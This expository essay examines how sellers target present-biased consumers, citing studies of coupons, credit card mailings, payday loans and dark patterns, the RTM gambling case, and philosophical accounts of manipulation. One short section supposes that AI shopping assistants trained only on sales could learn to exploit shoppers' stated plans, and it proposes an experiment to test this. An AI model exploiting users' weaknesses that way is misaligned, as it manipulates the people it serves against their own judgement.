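The researchers matched the model to online sales and advertising costs in 2021 and to the effects of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. In the matched model, all, some or hardly any weak-willed people may share their data. Welfare is 16.6 percent higher when they all share than when hardly any do, but the gap between strong-willed and weak-willed people is 11.3 percent wider. In an extended version where firms also use data to improve their products over time, letting people opt out narrows the gap by 13.8 percent but lowers welfare by 15.5 percent compared with sharing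 everything.

These figures support the case for personalisation as much as the case against it, but they apply only loosely to present bias. Liu and colleagues use the temptation preferences of Gul and Pesendorfer, under which resisting is tiring even for someone who succeeds. In their model, an advert can therefore harm a person who ignores it, whereas it would not harm a present-biased shopper who did the same. The model also leaves out naive people, because they would not use privacy to protect themselves. A naive person expects to resist whatever she sees, so she would probably share her data freely and then face the best-targeted temptations. Liu and colleagues inferred the strength of temptation from market totals rather than measuring it in individuals.

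### Credit card offers by post

Advertising records rarely show which offers each person received, but records of credit card offers mailed to households in the United States do. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, examined more than 1.3 million of these offers, which a representative set of households received between 1999 and 2016. They used software to record the interest rates and fees, the size of the print, the page on which each term appeared and how hard the text was to read.

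More than 90 percent of the credit card offer letters gave late fees, penalty interest rates or over-limit fees only on the back pages, usually in small print. Low introductory rates and rewards were almost always on the front. Less educated people got more offers with low introductory rates and high penalties. Compared with people who had not finished high school, those with graduate degrees were offered late fees that were 2 percent lower and over-limit fees that were 4 percent lower. They were also 11 percent less likely to be offered a low introductory rate, and their annual fees were 11.7 percent higher.

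These differences are small, but they appeared within the same bank and remained after Ru and Schoar controlled for income, credit score and age. Less educated people were also more likely to get an offer that was worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank at the same time.

People with higher credit scores got more offers with delayed charges, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that people short of cash want cards that let them pay later. Ru and Schoar also argue that a bank would advertise such terms clearly if customers were looking for them.

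When a state made its unemployment insurance more generous, borrowers who lost their jobs became less likely to default. Card companies responded by increasing the share of offers with low introductory rates by 18.9 percent, raising late fees by 2.7 percent, and moving more of the bad terms to the back of the offer. The response was stronger for less educated people. Card companies apparently limit this kind of selling when they fear that the customers it attracts will not repay.

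The study is strong evidence that companies target people who will overlook or misjudge costs, but weaker evidence that they target present bias. Ru and Schoar used education as a proxy for financial sophistication and did not measure present bias (β). The small print suggests inattention rather than present bias, because a lender has no need to hide a late fee from a borrower who is sure she will pay on time.

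### A gambler's profile

A betting company earns what its customers lose, so software that predicts a customer's value to the company also predicts her losses. An English court case has shown how Sky Betting and Gaming used such predictions. The claimant, known in court as RTM, was a problem gambler who used the company's services between 2017 and 2019. He sued it for tracking him and sending him targeted marketing, which he said made him gamble and lose more.

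According to Computer Weekly, the company kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Its marketing team used models of customers' behaviour, and the trial judgment described "something of a continuous feedback loop" in which customers' responses informed later campaigns. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* quotes RTM's side as saying that the data included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether she was of "high value". The company therefore had much of the information it needed to decide whom to send an offer and when.

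RTM won in the High Court in January 2025. The judge held that his gambling problem had compromised his choices so much that he had not validly consented to the tracking and marketing. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) and sent the case back to the High Court. It held that the test of consent is objective, so consent depends on what the customer indicated and in what circumstances, and his vulnerability is irrelevant.

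The UK Supreme Court then granted RTM partial permission to appeal on 28 September 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The issues he has raised include whether consent has a subjective element, so the law may change again.

Lord Justice Warby wrote in the lead appeal judgment (2026) that the company built its profiles mainly from customers' own transactions, and that there was no evidence it used cookies for the marketing RTM complained about. This corrects the popular account of how the profiling worked and shows that a seller can target people closely without tracking them across the internet.

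The trial judge made no finding that the company had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler. A model can pick out customers who respond to offers and bet heavily without identifying any of them as problem gamblers. The case cannot show how often this happens, and no court has yet decided what compensation, if any, the company owes RTM for his losses. Problem gambling also involves much more than a low β. For example, some gamblers believe that a win is due, and some bet to escape distress.

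### Assistants that talk to shoppers

AI shopping assistants, such as those Baek and colleagues mention on Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall sites, could give sellers information that sales records lack. If a shopper tells an assistant that she is trying to order fewer takeaways this month, the seller has a record of her plan, and any later order that breaks it is a possible sign of present bias. An assistant trained only to complete sales could learn which replies lead such shoppers to buy, much as coupon software learns which discounts work.

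The same conversation could also help her, because it would show whether she has planned for weeks to buy a washing machine and only needs to pay next month, or had decided not to buy anything. A seller that wanted to avoid causing regret could withhold the offer in the second case, which it could not do from sales figures alone.

An assistant may persuade shoppers because it gives good information, because they trust it, or because it wears them down, so counting how many people it persuades would not show whether it exploits present bias. To test this, researchers would need to ask people about their plans beforehand, randomly assign them to an assistant trained on sales or to a neutral one, and offer everyone both immediate treats and goods that arrive later. If present bias is the cause, the sales assistant's advantage should be larger for the treats and should come mainly from purchases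 that people had planned not to make.

### The case that buyers mostly gain

Sellers can usually raise sales by showing people what they want. Someone who likes gardening benefits from seeing seeds instead of fishing rods, and she spends less effort searching. The 16.6 percent welfare gain that Liu and colleagues estimate comes largely from such matches. The home decor retailer's best coupons went to people who opened its emails, many of whom were probably looking for a bargain.

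Targeting can even benefit people because of their present bias. The shopper with a β of 0.75 will not pay $100 now for a course that would later be worth $120 to her. If she can pay next month, she enrols and gains $20. The software that sent her a harmful offer for a treat would send her this one too, because she responds to both. Whether targeting present-biased people harms them therefore depends on what the seller is offering.

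The evidence for this optimistic view is weaker than it looks because companies measure revenue rather than customer welfare. A 4.5 percent rise in revenue could mean that customers found more things they liked or that loyal customers paid more. At the home decor retailer, the software by design gave smaller discounts to people who would have bought anyway. Baek and colleagues did not report whether customers as a group were better off.

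The optimistic view of targeting is most convincing for goods that arrive later and have prices people can easily compare. It is least convincing for immediate treats paid for later, loans with penalties, and gambling. In those markets, a seller can profit more from a customer's mistake than from her satisfaction, and sales figures do not show which produced the profit.

### Whether targeting follows β

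None of this evidence shows that sellers target consumers according to their β. The coupon researchers measured purchases, Ru and Schoar measured education, and the RTM case concerned one man's addiction. Liu and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. Di Maggio and Yao found evidence that online lenders use payment information to target borrowers with self-control problems. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from a randomised experiment that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. Showing that a seller targets by β would require evidence about both targeting and self-control for the same people.

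With a company's help, researchers could measure customers' β from choices about things they enjoy immediately, ask about their savings and plans, and then check whether the software sent more deferred-payment offers to customers with a low β.

Even a good study might find only a weak link between customers' β and the offers they get, because people's answers change from one test to the next. If the true correlation were 0.3, the measured one would be about 0.17, which a small study could easily miss. The software can observe thousands of a customer's real decisions, so it may respond to her present bias more accurately than researchers can measure it.

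## Where nudging ends and manipulation begins

Suppose researchers did show that a company's software sends more credit offers to people with a low β. Critics would call this manipulation, and the company would probably say it was giving customers what they respond to. Philosophers and lawyers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that would settle the dispute, mainly because some look at how the buyer thinks, others at what she can see, and others at what the seller is trying to do.

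### Nudges, dark patterns and deception

A nudge alters people's behaviour by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing prices much. A countdown timer fits this definition, but the discount it advertises does not, because a discount changes the price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, had in mind influences that help people make better choices. Sellers use the same techniques for their own benefit.

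A dark pattern is an interface design that benefits the seller by leading users to make choices they would not otherwise make. Some dark patterns deceive users, such as a false countdown timer. Others only make an action harder, such as a cancel button placed four menus deep.

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. People can also deceive with true statements, as when a charity describes its good work and leaves out how much of each donation pays for salaries.

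Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people good reasons, and from coercion, which forces them, though the categories overlap. Lying to a shopper is generally manipulative, but manipulation doesn't require deception, as when someone sulks until a friend gives in. A nudge may or may not be manipulative.

Defenders of nudges point out that every shop has to put something at eye level, so no layout is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

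### What makes an influence manipulative

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, argues that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, but it also makes the boundary imprecise, and Sunstein accepts that manipulation comes in degrees. He suggests that people who have been manipulated often feel betrayed afterwards, with good reason.

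Present bias is hard to fit into this account. Sunstein attributes impulsiveness and procrastination to the mind's fast, automatic processes, so he might count any appeal to present bias as manipulative. But in the beta-delta model, a shopper can think for an hour and still order the $40 dinner, because β changes how she weighs the present against the future however carefully she thinks.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The covertness requirement suits software that chooses an offer from hundreds of data points, but it is less convincing for a teenager who nags a parent for a new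 phone, since the parent will almost certainly notice.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes three "levers" in a person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. An influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move one of these levers away from what the influencer thinks is its ideal setting.

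On Noggle's account, tempting someone counts as manipulation even if the tempter says nothing false. In one of his examples, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Noggle argues in a later article, *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, that manipulative pressure works only on people who act against their own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia.

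This is the closest fit to the shopper who gives in and orders dinner, but only if she still thinks, while ordering, that she ought to cook. Another shopper with the same β may decide that the dinner is worth it tonight, and so reverse her plan without acting against her judgement.

*Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) describes a technique that isn't necessarily wrong. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level gives everyone the same fixed nudge. A hypernudge uses personal data to arrange the options for each person, and changes the arrangement as new data come in. It is harder to spot because a shopper can't learn much by comparing her screen with a friend's. That makes it more likely to be covert in Susser and colleagues' sense, but it may still serve the user well. For example, a banking app could learn when a customer tends to overspend and show her savings target an hour beforehand.

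### Five hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to five cases. Most of the answers are inferences from the definitions, because the philosophers and lawyers did not discuss all five.

| Is it manipulation? | Sunstein | Susser and colleagues | Noggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful timer on a sale that really ends | No | No | No, unless the seller wants more alarm than it thinks the deadline deserves |
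| A false timer that the shopper sees through | Only an attempt | No | Yes |
| A discount sent at the hour when she usually gives in | Yes, if she can't think it over properly | Yes, if she can't easily find out why it came then | Yes, if the sender thinks she would do better to refuse |
| An algorithm that no one designed to exploit anyone | No | Probably not | No |
| Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme | No | No, if the employer is open about it | No |

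A countdown timer that shows a real deadline tells the shopper something she needs to know. It resembles a reminder that a bill is due, which Sunstein does not count as manipulation. The deadline can still hurt her, as it did the shopper who bought a coffee machine without checking the rival's price, but that shopper had reasoned correctly about a situation the shop had set up. Noggle leaves such cases out of his analysis, and compares the difference between them and the cases he covers to the difference between herding cattle and riding a horse. Other writers do call it manipulation to arrange someone's situation so that she has to do what you want. On either view, the shopper's complaint is about the terms of the sale, and a more accurate timer would not resolve it.

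Noggle compares manipulation to lying. Someone who says what he believes is false has lied even if nobody believes him, and a shop that displays a false countdown timer has likewise acted manipulatively even if the shopper knows the timer is false. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden, so on their account this shopper has not been manipulated. Both positions make sense, because acting manipulatively is different from being manipulated. The seller's conduct is the better basis for a rule, since other shoppers will believe the same timer.

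Suppose a shopper with a β of 0.75 values a $40 dinner at $28 and would pay for it later. At full price, she weighs $28 against a discounted cost of $30 and doesn't order. Software that has learned when she usually gives in sends her a $4 coupon at nine on a Thursday evening. She now weighs $28 against $27, orders, and ends up $8 worse off. If the coupon had been for a dinner a week later, she would have discounted the benefit too, weighed $21 against $27, and refused.

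She can see the coupon but not why it came at nine, which makes this the clearest case for Susser and colleagues. *Online Manipulation* (2019), another article by the same three researchers, opens with a harsher example, in which journalists found that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". For Noggle, the answer depends on what the sender believes. The restaurant is not manipulating her if it thinks she is hungry at nine, but it is if it thinks she would be better off cooking. Sunstein's account covers the coupon most clearly if it works at nine because she is too tired to think.

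Sunstein and Noggle both hold that manipulation requires intent. Noggle argues that manipulation is like lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes, and that it makes little sense to forbid people to act manipulatively if they can't tell when they are doing it. By this standard, software trained only to raise sales does not manipulate anyone, and neither does the company if nobody there meant to exploit customers.

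Several philosophers discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think that manipulation doesn't require intent. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She makes them feel guilty, which seems manipulative, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it. Michael Klenk says the fault lies in not caring whether your method shows people any reason to act as you wish. Others still require intent and say that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense.

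Baron's version fits commercial software best. The company intends to influence customers, since that is why it built the system, but it may not intend how the system does so. Noggle is right that people need to be able to tell when they are breaking a rule, but a company can check whether its software has been searching for customers' weak moments.

Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow for employees who save too little for retirement. Employees agree now to save more later. Their contributions go up with the first pay cheque after each pay rise until they reach a set maximum. Employees can opt out at any time, according to Chicago Booth's *Save More Tomorrow*.

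The scheme uses present bias to raise saving. Suppose an employee who saves $100 gives up $100 worth of other things that month and gains $120 worth of benefit later. With a β of 0.75, she refuses to start today, because she values the later benefit at only $90. If she is asked to start next year, she discounts both amounts, weighs a $90 benefit against a $75 sacrifice, and agrees. When the first deduction comes, she would again prefer to skip it, but only by $10, so a form that takes $15 worth of effort is enough to keep her in. Leaving would also cancel later savings that she still wants, though this may not deter her if she tells herself that she will rejoin next month.

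In the first company to use the scheme, 78 percent of those offered it joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in it after the fourth pay rise. The participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay over 40 months.

A gym membership that renews automatically also relies on people being slow to undo what they agreed to in advance. None of the three accounts can distinguish it from the scheme by mechanism alone. Noggle distinguishes them by direction, since the scheme moves employees towards what they already think they should do. He likewise does not consider it manipulative for a psychologist to use conditioning to give a patient desires that match her own judgement, which he calls "non-rational counselling". Sunstein does not regard automatic pension enrolment as manipulative if the employer hides nothing and leaving is easy, partly because any default tends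 to stick.

The scheme can still be wrong for a particular employee. Someone with expensive credit card debt would often do better to repay that first. Sunstein worries that manipulators rarely know enough about other people's circumstances, and this worry applies to well-meaning employers too.

### The argument that exploiting present bias is manipulative

The strongest form of the charge against sellers does not depend on false claims or hidden terms. It goes like this:

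1. Some offers succeed only because the buyer gives extra weight to the present. She accepts them although she thinks she would do better to refuse.
2. She has not agreed to be influenced in this way.
3. The seller is responsible for aiming the offer at this weakness.
4. Anyone who uses a person's weakness, without her agreement, to lead her to a choice that she herself thinks is worse is manipulating her.

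So sellers who make such offers manipulate their buyers.

One objection to premise 1 is that all selling appeals to the present. A bakery lets the smell of bread drift into the street, and nobody minds. Sunstein adds that everyone knows what advertisements are for, and that it would be odd to condemn something people live with every day. This is right about selling in general, but the premise is much narrower. Most people who buy the bread would have been happy to plan it that morning. Of the people who order the $40 dinner, only some do so because of their β, and only some of those think they are making a mistake. The bakery also can't tell which of its customers are in that last group. The objection therefore holds for offers that go to everyone, but not for an offer sent to one person at nine o'clock because that is when she breaks her plans.

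One objection to premise 2 is that sophisticated buyers consent. Consent does matter a great deal, as in Sunstein's example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop. But foreseeing an influence is not the same as agreeing to it. A sophisticated shopper who knows that she will order the dinner would have paid last week to make the order impossible, so her foresight is a reason to think that she objects.

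The objection works better for contracts that people sign in advance. Some newspaper readers knew they would be slow to cancel and took the automatically renewing trial anyway, so they had presumably allowed for the extra months. Naive readers did not expect those months and so could not have agreed to them. Consent is therefore a good defence of selling subscriptions to sophisticated customers, but a poor defence of tempting people at the moment of purchase.

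One objection to premise 3 is that no intention lies behind an algorithm. This is correct about the software and, if manipulation requires the intention to lead someone astray, about a company that doesn't know how its sales arise. The objection is much weaker once managers know that an offer works mainly on people who had decided not to buy. If they keep sending it, they have chosen to use that weakness. Even without that knowledge, a company that was reckless about how its software worked would be manipulative by Baron's standard. Noggle would not call such a company manipulative, but he points out that an influence can be wrong on other grounds, and carelessness with customers' money is an obvious one.

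Sunstein and Susser and colleagues have most reason to object to premise 4 on the grounds that nothing is hidden and the shopper can think. A chocolate bar at the checkout is in plain view, and she can consider it while she queues. If manipulation has to be covert or cut deliberation short, tempting her with the bar is not manipulation.

The premise holds on Noggle's account, provided that the seller thinks the customer would do better to refuse. He seems right that open temptation can be manipulative. If a man puts a drink in front of a friend who is trying to stop drinking, hoping that he will give in, he is manipulating his friend even though both of them can see the glass. Sellers rarely know their customers that well. A restaurant that sends the same Friday coupon to its whole mailing list, and believes that the food is worth the price, has not manipulated the few people who order and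 regret it. A company comes much closer to manipulation if its records show which customers regret their Friday orders and it sends them the coupon because they keep ordering.

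## What counts as harm to the buyer, and how much has been measured

When a customer orders dinner on Friday and regrets it on Saturday, the beta-delta model describes both her wish for the dinner and her regret, but it doesn't settle which should determine whether the order harmed her. Economists have proposed several standards for deciding this, and the standards give different answers even for a very simple purchase.

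The shopper with a β of 0.75 buys an item worth $90 to her tonight and pays $100 for it next month. A week earlier, she would have refused it.

### Whose view decides

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge the purchase by the view the shopper held last week. This long-run view sets β to 1 for both pleasures and costs, so the purchase leaves her $10 worse off. The best argument for using it is that she agrees with it on every day except the day she buys, and even then she would apply it to a purchase next month. Using tonight's view instead would let her preference on one evening override her preference on every other day.

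The main objection to judging harm by a buyer's long-run preferences is that planning ahead doesn't make people wise. A buyer who made a plan last week may have been too strict about pleasures she could not yet feel. In 2006, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported that people looking back on the past week tended to regret choosing pleasure over work, while people looking back several years more often regretted choosing work. Judging by long-run preferences can also mean treating a sensible change of mind as a lapse.

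A more cautious standard treats the shopper on each date as a separate person and finds harm only if all of them are worse off. Tonight's purchase isn't harmful by this standard, because tonight's self values the benefit at $90 and the later payment at only $75. But suppose she makes the same purchase in four successive months. In the first month, she values that month's purchase at +$15 and each of the three later ones at 0.75 × (90 − 100) = −$7.50, for a total of −$7.50. Her later selves do worse because they are also paying for earlier purchases. Each self buys when her turn comes, but every one of them would rather have none of the purchases than all four.

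This standard is neutral, but its result depends on whether one counts the purchases separately or together. O'Donoghue and Rabin objected in 1999 that it also cannot be used to judge cases in which one self gains slightly and all the others lose a great deal.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists rely only on choices that do not conflict. Tonight the shopper would agree to pay up to $120 next month for the item, but a week earlier she would have agreed to pay only $90. Buying at $80 is therefore good for her and buying at $130 is bad, but at $100 her choices conflict. At that price, the approach can establish only that buying leaves her somewhere between $10 worse off and $20 better off.

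Bernheim and Rangel also let economists discard choices based on a misunderstanding of the facts, such as a purchase by someone who believes a false timer. Their approach relies less on the economist's judgement than the long-run view does, but it becomes less informative as present bias gets stronger. If the shopper's β were 0.5, the range of prices without a verdict would run from $90 to $180.

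Gul and Pesendorfer think a person's choices are economists' only evidence about what is good for her. If a shopper buys an item tonight, then on this view buying it was better for her tonight than not buying it. Her choices about which offers to face count too, so if she would have given up as much as $10 of next month's money to keep the offer away, she was better off without it. This approach stops experts from passing off their own tastes as the shopper's interests. But a naive shopper would have paid nothing to avoid the offer, so by this standard she suffers no harm, even though she makes the same purchase on the same terms.

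Robert Sugden, who worked on the experiments with four-second and twelve-second offers, objects to the idea of correcting people's preferences. He argues that it assumes a perfectly rational person inside the one who makes mistakes, and that psychology gives no reason to think such a person exists. He prefers to judge markets by the opportunities they give people, even if people's preferences change from day to day. By that standard, an offer does not harm a shopper who could have refused it.

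Sugden's approach doesn't require knowing the buyer's β, but it is hard to apply to people who pay for a savings account that locks up their money, since they are paying for fewer opportunities. Sugden has questioned how common it is to want such restrictions. Some selling methods can still count as harmful by his standard. A deadline that stops a shopper from comparing prices takes an opportunity away from her, and so does a cancel button four menus deep.

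| Standard | Verdict on paying $100 next month for $90 of pleasure tonight |
|---|---|
| Long-run view | She loses $10 |
| Every self must be worse off | No verdict on one purchase, harm from four in a row |
| Only choices that do not conflict | Anything from a loss of $10 to a gain of $20 |
| Choice alone | Buying does not harm her, but receiving the offer does if she would have paid to avoid it |
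| Opportunity | No harm |

The long-run view is the most useful of these for measurement because it gives a number. It is most persuasive when the shopper made a plan, broke it, and still thinks the plan was right.

The standards agree much more about deception than about present bias. Suppose a shop's lie leads a shopper with no present bias to pay $100 for an item she thinks is worth $120 but is actually worth $90. All her selves would have refused if they had known the truth, and she did not have the opportunity she thought she had. It therefore matters how much of any measured loss comes from present bias, because that part counts as harm on some standards but not on others.

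### Payday loans

The most thorough attempt to measure the harm from present bias in a real market concerns payday loans, small loans due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States they typically cost $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 percent. In 2011 and 2012, borrowers followed more than 80 percent of these loans with another within 30 days. Critics see this repeat borrowing as a trap for people who wrongly expect to repay on time.

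Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, surveyed 1,205 borrowers in 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019. They asked borrowers how likely they were to take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks, then checked a state-wide database. The average answer was 70 percent, and 74 percent of the control group borrowed again. The least experienced quarter, who had taken no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The others were right on average. The 103 experts surveyed had predicted that borrowers would underestimate their chance by 30 points.

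The researchers also tested whether borrowers wanted to borrow less than they expected to. They offered a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt for the eight weeks and measured how much guaranteed money each borrower would accept instead. Suppose the reward would cut a borrower's chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. Her 50 percent chance of collecting it is worth $50. But to collect it she would sometimes have to go without a loan she would otherwise have taken, a loss she values at about $10 on average. If she is happy with her own future choices, the reward is therefore worth about $40 to her. If she values it at more than that, she sees the pressure to borrow less as a benefit in itself.

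Borrowers valued the reward 30 percent more highly than consistent, risk-neutral borrowers would have, although a separate test showed that they disliked risk. From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimated an average β of between 0.74 and 0.83, close to the 0.75 in the meta-analysis of non-monetary rewards. The β that borrowers believed they had was only slightly higher, at 0.76 to 0.87.

The researchers put these values into a model of borrowing and judged the results by the long-run view. Under a $500 limit on loans, borrowers got 89 to 96 percent of the benefit that people with no present bias would get, so present bias reduced their benefit by 4 to 11 percent. In a version that combined several assumptions unfavourable to borrowers, the loss was still below 30 percent. A ban lowered estimated welfare, whether borrowers then had no expensive credit or turned to loans with a 25 percent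 fee.

The losses are modest because most borrowers know roughly what a loan will cost them. Allcott and colleagues show that, for someone who foresees her present bias, the bias multiplies the cost of repaying by at most

1 / (1 − (1 − β) × μ)

where μ is the chance that she reborrows each time the loan falls due. For the inexperienced borrowers, the researchers used a β of 0.70 and a μ of 0.75, so repaying costs up to 1.29 times what it would cost without present bias. These borrowers believe their β is 0.78, which gives 1.20. If they learn from the first few loans, they underestimate the cost by only about 7 percent when they first borrow. That is enough to make them borrow somewhat too much, but not enough to wipe out the benefit of the loan.

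In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, by contrast, a borrower who misjudged her β by 0.05 could end up with a completely different repayment schedule. Their result holds only if nothing unexpected happens between signing and repaying. Payday borrowers' finances vary from one fortnight to the next, and many repay in a good fortnight whatever their β, so a small error about self-control changes the outcome only a little.

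The study attributes the whole shortfall of 4 to 11 percent to present bias and misprediction, because its model includes no other mistakes by borrowers. The researchers argue that borrowers can easily see the fees, which leaves little room for deception. But overoptimism about future income would produce the same gap between predicted and actual borrowing as overconfidence about self-control. Borrowers may also be unaware of cheaper credit. The model begins when someone already needs a loan, so it leaves out any earlier overspending that created the need.

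Experienced borrowers may be accurate partly because the most present-biased people tried the loans, did badly and stopped. The results also come from a market with limits on loan size, so they are not evidence for removing those limits. But using the long-run view makes the researchers' conclusion about bans harder to reach. They note that most other standards would probably make regulation look worse, since those standards find less harm in present bias.

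A lack of money can ruin even people who have no bias. In *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?*, Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2025) use a model to prove that people who plan their spending perfectly can still run out of money early if they face compulsory payments or persuasive software that adds impulse purchases to their budget. For example, someone who earns $2,000 a month and needs $1,900 to live on will use up $600 of savings in a year if she also has to pay $150 a month in subscriptions and fees. The model assumes the extra spending instead of measuring it, so it shows how this harm could happen but not how common it is.

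### What regret can measure

Present bias can distort buyers' answers when they are asked whether they regret a purchase, although asking seems simpler than building a model. A shopper who pays $100 next month for something worth $120 to her gains $20 on the long-run view. If a researcher calls on the day the bill arrives, she may say she regrets buying it, because the pleasure is over and the cost is immediate. If the researcher calls while she is still enjoying the purchase, she may be content even if it was worth only $80 to her.

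Buyers also regret purchases for reasons other than present bias, such as a seller's false claim or a term they misread. The extra returns after pressure messages and the overdraft fees among users of buy now, pay later loans are similarly hard to trace to a single cause.

To link regret to present bias, researchers would have to question buyers before the purchase, at the time and well afterwards. A lapse should appear as a plan not to buy, followed by a purchase and a later judgement that the plan was right. The payday study came close to measuring the plan. In its survey, 54 percent of borrowers said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 percent wanted none. But this is a wish about the future, and many people who hold it may still think their last loan was worth it.

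### Who gives in to dark patterns

In 2021, the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on Americans who thought they were being offered protection against identity theft. People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as those who saw a neutral offer, and people who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild versions.

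Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, got a different result in Britain. The researchers invented a new investment product, asked people to evaluate its website, and then offered them the chance to invest at least £10. Some saw a neutral offer. Others saw an offer with a pale grey reject button, one that made them click through two screens with no way to refuse, or one worded to shame people who refused. Those who accepted reached an ordinary payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel.

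| Offer | Clicked to accept | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Reject button in grey | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens with no way to refuse | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Shaming words | 55.4% | 11.3% |

All three designs led more people to accept, but only the grey button had a clear effect on payment. It nearly doubled the share who paid, so almost half of the people who bought after seeing it would probably not have bought after a neutral offer. Most of the effect of the other two designs disappeared at the payment page. An experiment that stops at the first click will therefore overestimate how much money dark patterns cost people who still have to enter their card details. The overestimate will be smaller for shops that already store those details.

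Income and education made no significant difference to how well the designs worked. Older people were slightly more likely to accept after seeing the grey button or the shaming words, by about 5 percentage points for every ten years of age, according to estimates from Zac and colleagues' data. They seemed less likely to accept after seeing the two screens, though the evidence for this was weak. The researchers suggest that older people were more patient and so minded the extra screens less.

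The two studies may disagree about education because they set people different tasks. Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants that they had already been signed up and would be billed monthly after six free months unless they declined. Zac and colleagues point out that those participants hardly reacted to the price, perhaps because they did not believe they would have to pay it. Less educated people may have been more willing to believe the offer, or less likely to read it closely.

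Other research is also mixed. Zac and colleagues cite a study in which the ability to spot dark patterns did not vary with age or education. They also cite Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who tested Americans for 17 biases and found that the median person had 10. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and the least educated. Education is therefore a poor way of picking out vulnerable buyers. Less educated people may still lose more money, because sellers send them worse offers, as the American credit card companies did.

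Present bias probably explains little of what the British experiment found. An investment costs money now and pays off later, so present bias should have made people refuse it. The grey button works through attention, by making one option easy to overlook. Present bias could matter for the two screens, since refusing took immediate effort, but that design had no reliable effect on payment. Participants' ratings of their own patience and impulsiveness did not predict who accepted, although self-ratings are a crude substitute for measuring β.

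Luguri and Strahilevitz's offer was more likely to draw in present-biased people, because refusing took effort immediately and the bills came months later. They did not measure present bias (β) either, so we can't tell how much of their effect came from present bias and how much from confusion or inattention.

### A yearly figure for Europe

The European Commission estimates in its *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of EU consumer law* (2024) that problems people experience online cost them €7.9 billion a year across the EU, with the highest losses among younger people. That is about €18 per resident. The Commission calls the figure conservative, and it covers only financial losses, not wasted time or harm to mental health.

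The Commission reviewed problems including deceptive and addictive designs, targeting of people's vulnerabilities, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, unfair contract terms and influencer marketing. It did not divide the €7.9 billion among them. Deceptive designs and unfair terms can cost people money without any present bias. Present bias could contribute to losses from unwanted subscriptions by leading people to put off cancelling, but so could forgetting. None of the total can safely be assigned to present bias.

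The European Commission adopted its *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* on 11 November 2026. It covers dark patterns, automatic renewals and practices that encourage overspending, among other things. The accompanying impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, as *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports. This figure includes the value of lost time, such as time wasted on a confusing menu, which harms buyers whatever their degree of present bias. It also estimates what the measures would prevent rather than everything consumers lose. For both reasons, it does not show that losses have nearly doubled since 2024.

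Estimates of this kind may also miss most of the harm that present bias causes. With a β of 0.75, the bias makes a shopper order €40 dinners that are worth between €30 and €40 to her. If their values are spread evenly over that range, then on the long-run view she loses an average of €5 per dinner. At three or four such dinners a year for every resident of the European Union, the losses would total about €7.9 billion. Few people would describe a dinner they enjoyed, at a price they knew, as a problem they had experienced online. None of these studies counted such dinners, and by Sugden's standard there would be no loss to count.

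## Which protections work

A shopper can't return a dinner she has eaten, so protection against that kind of purchase has to work before she orders. For a coat or a subscription, it can also work afterwards. Lawmakers and app designers can change how long a buyer has to decide, how much effort it takes to buy or leave, what she knows, and how much she can spend. None of these changes her present bias (β). A naive shopper sees no need for protection, so most protections that help her have to apply without her asking.

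### Delay and the right to cancel

Suppose restaurants could deliver only to people who had ordered the day before. The shopper with a β of 0.75 would weigh $24 against $30 and cook, whether or not she knew about her present bias. But the rule would also stop someone with no present bias from ordering a $40 dinner when she comes home unexpectedly late. If that dinner is worth $45 to her that night, she loses $5.

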